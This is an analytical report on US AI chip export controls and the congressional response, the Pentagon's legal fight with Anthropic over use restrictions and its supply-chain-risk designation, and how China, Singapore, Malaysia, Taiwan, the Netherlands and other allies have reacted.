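**Diplomacy with Beijing** is the explanation with the most evidence. Axios's sources said Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against Megaspeed because he feared escalating the trade war. The Washington Post reported that Trump had told Lutnick three times to pursue further chip restrictions and that Lutnick had objected for the same reason. The two accounts may share sources, but Trump's remarks support them. The timing also fits, since BIS stopped adding names to the Entity List in October 2025, while Washington and Beijing were negotiating a trade truce.

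Bessent also wanted a deal with China, so the two men seem to have disagreed about whether holding back would help get one. A source familiar with the July talks told Axios that China had already adopted measures that "create new risks for U.S. firms." Sparing Megaspeed gained the United States nothing if Beijing was going to take such measures anyway, but listing the company could provoke more of them if Beijing was holding back because Washington was.

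**Different readings of the evidence** are the least supported explanation for the disagreement. In the published accounts, Lutnick never argues that the intelligence about Megaspeed was wrong, though he may have done so in classified meetings.

Trump's inconsistency may also have contributed. He reportedly approved restrictions several times, but he promised Nvidia sales in China and praised his relationship with President Xi Jinping. An official who delayed a restriction might have been defying the president or correctly guessing that he would change his mind. Trump's remarks on November 16 make the second more plausible.

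### How Congress wants to limit officials' discretion

Members of Congress objected to this mixing of security and trade policy well before the Megaspeed scandal. In July 2025, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) complained to Lutnick that the administration was using chip controls as "a bargaining chip" with China, and reminded him of the purposes ECRA sets for them. Senate Democrats pressed Trump again when he met Xi in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). By then Republicans were also writing limits into law.

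The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a way for Congress to review chip sales as it reviews arms sales. Nair reported that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026, by 42 votes to 2, gave Congress 30 days to block a license by joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, which limits this power. Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way, and Trump vetoed three attempts in 2019.

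The version in the final defense bill has a different mechanism. Senator Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor, described its main provisions in a press release that WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) reproduces:

- It bans exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months.
- Before licensing less advanced AI chips, Commerce must certify to Congress that the exports won't reduce American supply, break existing rules on users and uses, or help unauthorized people gain remote access.
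- Commerce must license these exports and can't give blanket approvals.

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the ban covers Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200. BIS already refuses to let Nvidia sell those chips to China, so the immediate effect on sales would be small. But a statute would stop BIS from reversing that policy, which it can now do almost overnight. Trump therefore could not offer Xi Blackwell chips in a trade deal while the ban lasted.

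The certification is a weaker limit because Commerce makes it, and Banks's summary includes no requirement that State or Defense agree. Commerce also can't know in advance that nobody will misuse a chip over the internet, so it might certify sales on little evidence or stop approving them.

Sacks objected that the bill would "take away President Trump's authorities." It would, and its supporters intend it to. Huang argued that it would make American companies less competitive, and former Republican congressman Todd Tiahrt made a similar case against adding chip controls to the defense bill in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). The commercial objection is weak for Blackwell chips, because Nvidia currently can't sell them to China and has plenty of other customers for them. It is stronger for the H200, because the certification could delay sales that BIS currently allows.

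**The GAIN AI Act**, also from Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of that year's defense bill, but negotiators dropped it from the final text. Nvidia argued that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, so the bill would restrict competition to solve a problem that did not exist. Banks says the January 2026 rule on the H200 adopted the bill's core principles. The rule protects American supply, but relies on the seller's assurances and gives American buyers no right to the chips.

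### Why use the defense bill?

The National Defense Authorization Act sets military policy, and Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The president must accept or veto the whole bill, which makes it useful for passing measures he might veto as separate bills. Congress can also override a veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the 2021 act.

Senator Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) in July 2026 (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)). Nvidia and AMD then lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding three export control bills to the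 NDAA: Banks's bill; the Chip Security Act, which aims to track smuggled chips; and the Match Act, which restricts exports of chipmaking machines.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is dated December 8. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), Bloomberg reported that day that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days, with bipartisan support. The controls would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

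### The inquiries into Commerce

Congress is also investigating how officials used their existing powers. Huang testified behind closed doors to two House committees and then, on December 3, publicly to the Senate Banking Committee. Scott opened that hearing by promising to find out "who knew what and when they knew it." Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked why the government had let Nvidia put security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

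Lawmakers want Lutnick to explain why Commerce took so long to list Megaspeed and whether Nvidia influenced the investigators. The New York Times reported that Kessler abruptly stopped an inquiry into Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, said there was "an appearance, I emphasize an appearance" that Commerce was not enforcing the controls. Kennedy has not presented specific evidence that the department knowingly let chips reach China (Hanson, 2026, *GOP senator threatens to subpoena Trump Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick*).

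Lutnick had agreed to testify on December 10, but Kennedy said on December 1 that Lutnick was no longer willing to appear. Lutnick accepted a new date after subpoena threats and White House involvement, and the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify "voluntarily" on December 17.

On December 3 the Senate Banking Committee authorized Scott to subpoena Lutnick without another vote if Lutnick fails to appear. Republican Thom Tillis had pushed for the motion, and nobody audibly opposed it. The threat is mainly political, because the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute an official who defies a subpoena. But Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and can then continue the inquiry with their own subpoenas.

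Mollman reported that some lawmakers have gone further and suggested taking export controls away from Lutnick, withholding his department's funding or removing him from office. Giving the controls to a department that doesn't promote exports would remove one conflict of interest, but it would not settle the dispute over China because the new department would still answer to the president.

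## How do military and civilian officials differ over AI companies?

Officials' views of AI companies depend more on their jobs than on whether they are military or civilian. In 2026 the Defense Department removed Anthropic's models from its systems on the orders of civilian officials at the Pentagon, while other parts of the government were seeking to use the models. Civilian departments had also cut the company off at first.

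Three groups are involved, and two of them work in the Defense Department. Uniformed officers command forces and use the technology, but they rarely criticize their superiors in public. The Defense Department's leaders are political appointees, and by law the secretary is a civilian. Two of them ran the dispute with Anthropic: Secretary Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is under secretary for research and engineering. Officials in civilian departments, such as Commerce and Treasury, buy AI for their own staff and in some cases regulate the companies that make it. (The Defense Department has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.)

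### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," meaning killing without a human decision.

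In fall 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously and that AI allowed surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI makes that data much easier to analyze.

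The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not overrule the government's lawful military decisions. Michael also objected that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its restrictions. If so, he had good reason to object, because a commander in combat can't wait for a company's approval. But the restrictions existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of stopping it.

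On February 24, 2026, Hegseth told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding meant to keep dangerous suppliers out of military systems. He might instead use the 1950 Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.

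Hegseth's two threats seem to contradict each other, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, took this as evidence that he did not really fear sabotage. The threats make more sense as bargaining, because carrying out either one would have freed the Pentagon from Anthropic's terms.

### Two designations under two laws

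Anthropic received two letters on March 4, each based on a different statute, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The difference in wording largely explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
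| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2 votes to 1 (September 25, 2026) |
| Position in early December 2026 | Set aside, though appeals could take years | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

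Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

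The government could not sustain the first of these reasons in the California case. Anthropic showed that it could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version, but conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining claim was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic.

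Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no power to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. She noted that on March 4, two days after writing his memo, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here." She granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

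The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 act. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without a bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and the military can't keep using old versions forever. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

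Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the act does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The majority is right that a military relying on regular updates has to trust whoever makes them. But every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on this reading of "manipulate" the Pentagon could designate almost any of them. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy elsewhere. The court answered that contractors had also built Claude into military systems, and that checking each use would have been slow and uncertain. That is a good reason to exclude Claude broadly from those systems,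 but a weaker one for calling the company a security risk.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges differed more sharply over the government's motive, partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin reviewed the president's and Hegseth's posts and the government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed the Pentagon's formal exclusion.

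On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the petition, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. The court does not appear to have decided by early December.

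A win might not bring back Anthropic's military business. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites a BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing the model by the end of August, but it was in too many systems.

### What civilian departments did

Civilian departments initially complied with the president's order. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude the same day. The State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was "terminating all use" of its products. Lin later found that eight civilian agencies had issued unlawful orders against the company. Five others, including Commerce and NASA, had taken steps that she did not consider final.

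On March 26 Lin temporarily blocked the order, so agencies could use Claude again. On April 7 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which gave agencies a reason to want it. Ten days later Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together. News reports in the court record said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that NASA had begun deploying it.

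The timing suggests that civilian agencies never shared the Pentagon's objection to Anthropic's terms. They cut the company off because the president told them to, and some came back once they were allowed to and had something to gain. The April reports do not show how many agencies ended up using the model.

When Commerce began easing its June export control on Anthropic's two newest models, federal agencies were among the first users it approved. Hegseth had publicly welcomed the control. He wrote that "every passing day" confirmed the Pentagon's decision to expel Anthropic "forever," according to Rozenshtein.

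The June control did little to support Hegseth's case. Commerce acted because it thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to keep dangerous abilities from strangers, whereas the Pentagon had excluded the company for insisting on limits that the military did not want. Commerce could also settle quickly because it asked for a better safeguard, which Anthropic was able to provide. The Pentagon was asking Anthropic to drop two restrictions that the company considered a matter of principle.

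### Where the intelligence agencies stand

The intelligence agencies have mostly been customers of Anthropic. They were among Claude's first government users, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, had reportedly begun deploying Mythos by April. HSF Kramer cites a June news report that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems.

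The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department and normally led by a serving general or admiral, was reportedly adopting a new Anthropic model, Mythos, while the department was removing the company's older ones. The D.C. Circuit had refused on April 8 to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, though the department had allowed 180 days to phase out Anthropic's products. The NSA looks for flaws in software, so it has an obvious use for Mythos, and the dispute over autonomous weapons matters little to that work.

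No intelligence agency appears to have publicly defended or criticized the designation. Intelligence officials have favored tighter export controls on China, and joined the White House in pressing Commerce to act against Megaspeed. An agency can consistently want an American company's best model and want to keep American chips from China, since both help it stay ahead of foreign rivals.

### Did the Pentagon consider pressuring Nvidia's board?

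In November 2026 the Washington Post, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had talked about using the Defense Production Act to press Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, which the board then did (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*).

The act lets the president make companies put national security orders ahead of commercial ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* points out that it does not let the president choose a private company's executives. The threat would therefore have been indirect. An unnamed administration official told the Post that the government could use the law to make Nvidia do more military work, at the expense of its profits.

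The Pentagon denied the report. A department official told Cook that the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth, his deputy Steve Feinberg, nor Michael had made such a proposal. All the sources on both sides are anonymous. Nobody disputes that Hegseth raised the same law with Anthropic in February, which makes the report plausible but doesn't confirm it. Even if the discussions took place, there is no evidence that anyone delivered the threat. Trump said he himself had "convinced" the board.

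If the report is accurate, alliances can also shift quickly. Hegseth had backed Bessent on Megaspeed early in the month, but his department was reportedly soon looking for ways to restore Huang, while Bessent wanted an outsider to run Nvidia. The Pentagon could want both stricter controls on China and the chief executive it thought best for its main chip supplier without contradicting itself.

### What surveys say about officers

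No published survey appears to compare serving officers and civilian officials on the same questions about AI companies. The closest evidence comes from separate surveys conducted before the Anthropic dispute, and their percentages are not comparable because the questions differed.

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers studying at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. He described military AI systems with different features and asked how much the officers would trust them. They trusted a system more when a human oversaw it and when its purpose was not lethal. He also found that officers could support adopting AI they did not fully trust. Their views may differ from those of junior officers who would operate the systems.

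The public is wary of removing human control altogether. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos asked adults in 28 countries about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. About 62 percent opposed their use in war and 21 percent supported it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on such weapons, commissioned the poll.

The best-known survey on cooperation with companies covers engineers rather than officials. In 2022 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, asked software engineers how comfortable they were with various military uses of AI. Most accepted a wide range of uses, but about a third of those at three large Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal ones. RAND concluded that there was no unbridgeable divide between Silicon Valley and the Pentagon.

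The officers' preference for human oversight is closer to Anthropic's position than Hegseth's rhetoric suggests. But an officer can want a human to approve every strike and still think that commanders, not a supplier, should set that rule. None of these surveys covered who should set the rule, which was the central question in the dispute.

### Customer, regulator and user

Much of the Pentagon's position could be expected of any powerful customer. HSF Kramer reports that around the time of the designation, the government proposed contract terms that would let it use all the AI tools it buys as it wishes, for civilian as well as military work. The demand for "all lawful uses" therefore extended beyond the armed forces, and the Pentagon differed mainly in how it responded to a refusal.

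Regulators, unlike military users, want more limits on a model because they worry about what other people will do with it. This is why the same administration could demand stronger safeguards on Fable in June while fighting in court for fewer limits on its own use of Claude. A developer can meet both demands on the technical side by making separate versions, and Anthropic already had Claude Gov models for national security users. It is harder to settle who decides what the government's version may do.

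Interruptions are also a greater concern in war, because an office can wait a day for a software supplier to fix a problem, but a unit in combat may not be able to. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). That argument would apply even to a supplier that accepted every term, since its model could still fall behind or fail. It is a reason to buy from several companies, but not to exclude one of the best.

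There is little direct evidence of what serving officers thought of the ban. Michael said that troops using Maven, the military's main system for analyzing battlefield data, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude. He had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to stress this. One unnamed official, who may have been a civilian, told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official mainly attributed this to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents.

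*Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, generals and combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in each region, began calling small military AI companies. The calls suggest that the officers needed a replacement, but they don't show whether the officers agreed with the decision.

A group of retired officers joined former civilian heads of the armed services in filing a brief that supported Anthropic, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The retired officers may not represent those still serving. But serving officers would have risked their careers by publicly opposing the ban, so the lack of public dissent is poor evidence that the military supported it.

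## How do China and other governments respond?

China has responded to the US controls by limiting how many of the American chips that the US allows them to buy its companies may import, to protect Chinese chipmakers, and by restricting exports that other countries need, above all rare earths. Singapore, Malaysia, Taiwan and the Netherlands have tightened some of their own rules but have not adopted Washington's whole policy. The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 alarmed politicians in allied countries, but no allied government appears to have changed its policy because of it.

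### Beijing's limits on American chips

Chinese officials changed course on Nvidia's H200 several times in January 2026. Early in the month they asked some technology companies to halt their orders, according to *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026). Customs agents were then told to block the chip, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese customs told to block H200 imports, report claims* cites their account and notes that it was unclear whether the block was temporary. By the end of the month China had approved a first batch for import, according to Tanna and Mishra.

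Beijing gave these instructions privately, so almost everything known about them comes from unnamed sources. Officials can also reverse a private instruction without admitting they have changed their minds.

In July Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they applied for approval and said how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing wanted to temporarily ease a shortage of training chips without giving up on self-sufficiency.

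Deccan Chronicle reported in August that the United States had cleared companies to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, but that Chinese regulators wanted most of the chips kept outside the mainland. The regulators said companies could use Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. A company in Beijing can run chips in a Hong Kong data center remotely, so this could give developers American computing power while reserving mainland data centers for Chinese chips. Developers can't use the chips while they are in storage, however, and hundreds of thousands reportedly were in November.

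The policy is expensive for Chinese developers. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips, according to AsiaOne.

### Rare earths and the Affiliates Rule

Rare earths are 17 metals used in powerful magnets, among other things. Makers of cars, weapons and chip equipment need them, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with the United States, China began requiring export licenses for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Some foreign carmakers soon had to pause production.

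On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader restrictions. They would have covered products made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of their value. This copied the idea behind the American foreign direct product rule. Chinese officials would have reviewed exports case by case if they were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

The announcement came ten days after the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) Affiliates Rule took effect. The Entity List had applied only to the organizations it named, so a listed company could often buy through a subsidiary. According to BIS, the new rule automatically extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed organizations. Their stakes were added together, so if one listed company owned 30 percent of a distributor and another owned 25 percent, the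 distributor needed the same licenses as its owners.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea at the end of October.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| September 29, 2025 | Affiliates Rule takes effect | |
| October 9 | | Announces the broader rare-earth restrictions |
| October 10 | Trump threatens an extra 100 percent tariff | |
| November 10 | Suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Has suspended the October restrictions for a year |
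| November 5, 2026 | Files an extension of the suspension to January 10, 2027 | |

Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* links the American and Chinese suspensions, and Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) calls the American one a key concession. China also promised general licenses for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says this effectively removed some controls dating from 2023.

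Formally, China gave up more, because it relaxed older controls as well as the new ones. But China can easily delay or withdraw a license, and American factories can't quickly replace Chinese magnets. The United States gave up a rule that closed a real gap in the Entity List. China's October restrictions were long and technical, so it had probably been preparing them before BIS acted, and the Affiliates Rule may have determined their timing more than their content.

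The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed the extension on the same day that Trump reportedly told his cabinet to go ahead with tougher chip controls. Washington was therefore delaying one restriction to preserve the truce while preparing another that could endanger it. The extension gives no reason for the January date and mentions no Chinese concession in return. The Affiliates Rule will return when the suspension ends unless BIS acts again, so a short extension keeps pressure on Beijing during talks. It also leaves exporters unable to plan, because a supplier with a long contract has to know now who owns its Chinese customer in case the sale needs a license in January.

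### China's controls on AI technology, and the Manus case

China has controlled exports of some AI technology since August 2020. Soon after Trump ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalized recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that need an export license. This gave it a say in any sale that included TikTok's algorithm. The American business passed to a joint venture in January 2026, under a deal in which ByteDance licensed the algorithm rather than selling it.

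China's best-known action against an AI company used a different law. Manus makes an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Its Chinese founders had moved its headquarters to Singapore and cut its staff in China before Meta bought it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

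China's commerce ministry announced on January 8 that it would look into Meta's acquisition of Manus, and reminded companies that technology exports and data transfers must comply with Chinese law. In March, officials called the two founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country, according to Reuters reporting cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27, China prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it, four months after Meta completed it (Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026)).

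The order came from the office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, similar to the American committee that screens foreign purchases of US companies. According to Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, it was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI industry. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks officials also worried that Manus's algorithms and system designs, largely developed in China, would go abroad without an export license. Zhou infers this from the circumstances, and no one has shown that China found Manus in breach of its export controls.

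Meta complied. From the beginning of June, it barred Manus staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By early September, Manus was independent again under its founders, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports.

Beijing treated Manus as Chinese because its people and technology came from China, despite its Singapore address. BIS similarly requires a license to send chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Frankfurt. Founders who move their company out of China may therefore still need Beijing's permission to sell it to Americans, and may still struggle to convince Washington that it is no longer Chinese.

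### Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

Singapore enforces only its own laws against diversion. Its government told parliament in 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it can prosecute people who lie to suppliers. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud over servers that prosecutors valued at about $390 million, and the case does not appear to have reached a verdict. Police investigating Megaspeed have so far issued a warning to its former chief executive and have not charged the company. However, a buyer who told the supplier the truth about a Chinese customer might break no Singaporean law.

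In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that every export, transshipment or transit of high-performance American AI chips would need a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that Malaysia largely took its definition of these chips from US category 3A090.

Malaysia's procedure is broader but weaker than the announcement. It covers chips from any country, but an exporter has to file a form only if the shipment might involve a restricted activity, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*. The exporter files 30 days ahead, and officials then decide whether the shipment needs a permit. The procedure therefore relies heavily on exporters to report their own suspicions, which smugglers won't do. It also covers only chips that leave or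 pass through Malaysia, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in Johor. Malaysia notified the World Trade Organization of the measure in July 2026, and the WTO's *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026) lists it as still in force. There is no public record of how many permits officials have refused.

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers, so Taiwanese companies need government approval to supply them. TSMC had already stopped selling to Huawei in 2020, but the listing also covers smaller suppliers of materials and equipment. It would not have blocked the chips TSMC made for Sophgo, because Sophgo was the official customer.

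Singapore and Malaysia are among the five countries whose chip imports need a US license under the November 2026 rule, despite Singapore's prosecutions and Malaysia's permits. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the countries posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion."

Singapore's public response was restrained. Its ministries said they were studying the rule, consulting affected companies and talking to US officials about its scope (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). A government spokesperson called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using it to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wants to secure "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access'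 to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026). She also said Singapore and the United States had agreed to keep communicating about the Megaspeed and Supermicro investigations (AsiaOne, *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls*, 2026).

Singapore has issued statements but announced no countermeasure. Its ministries mentioned the exemption for American-owned companies but did not criticize it, even though it favors competitors of Singapore's own data center operators. Singapore probably has more to gain by negotiating easier licenses than by retaliating.

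### How the Netherlands weighs ASML's sales

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. In September 2023 it also began requiring licenses for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines. SMIC uses this older technology to make Huawei's processors.

The United States wanted broader controls, and in October 2023 it claimed authority over two somewhat older models of ASML's chipmaking machines because they contain American parts. A year later the Dutch government imposed its own license requirement on those models. The change did little to reduce sales, but the Dutch government now decides on ASML's license applications for them instead of the US government. Dick Schoof, prime minister at the time, said his government would also consider ASML's economic interests.

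China accounted for about 29 percent of ASML's machine sales by value in 2023 and about 41 percent in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers bought the machines they still could. The Dutch policy has therefore cost ASML much less than one would expect from the list of banned machines, and has given Chinese factories time to stock up. The Match Act, which Congress is adding to the US defense bill, could take some of these choices away from the Dutch government.

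The Dutch have also seen how China can retaliate. Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, belongs to Wingtech, a Chinese company on the Entity List, so the Affiliates Rule would have covered it. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that technology would move to China. Beijing stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in Europe and Japan warned of shortages. The Dutch suspended their order in November, after China began allowing exports again. Nexperia's chips are simple and cheap, which shows that a country can have leverage without controlling the most advanced technology.

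### Allies after the June shutdown

The directive of June 12, 2026 cut off Anthropic's customers in allied countries without notice. Britain had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), but British users still lost access. Al Carns, a member of parliament and former armed forces minister, complained that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost a model they were testing. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight." Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes both men, neither of whom was in government.

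The policies that commentators cited alongside these remarks seem to predate the shutdown. Earlier in June, the European Commission had proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package, which aims to strengthen Europe's chips, AI and cloud industries. Canada's AI strategy, which promises more "sovereignty", was released in the same week as the directive, too early to be a response to it. The shutdown may still help such plans win support and money.

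Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, argues that allies have learned that Washington can use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, and that they will remember it. The first claim is hard to dispute, but the models also became unavailable to Americans and returned in under three weeks, so an ally could also conclude that it needs a backup more than a national champion. A government can keep a second supplier under contract, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where nobody abroad can switch it off. However, the best open-weight models are Chinese, so relying on them would carry a different kind of risk. After the shutdown, Brian Hengesbaugh, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, similarly advised companies to plan for losing access to a model.
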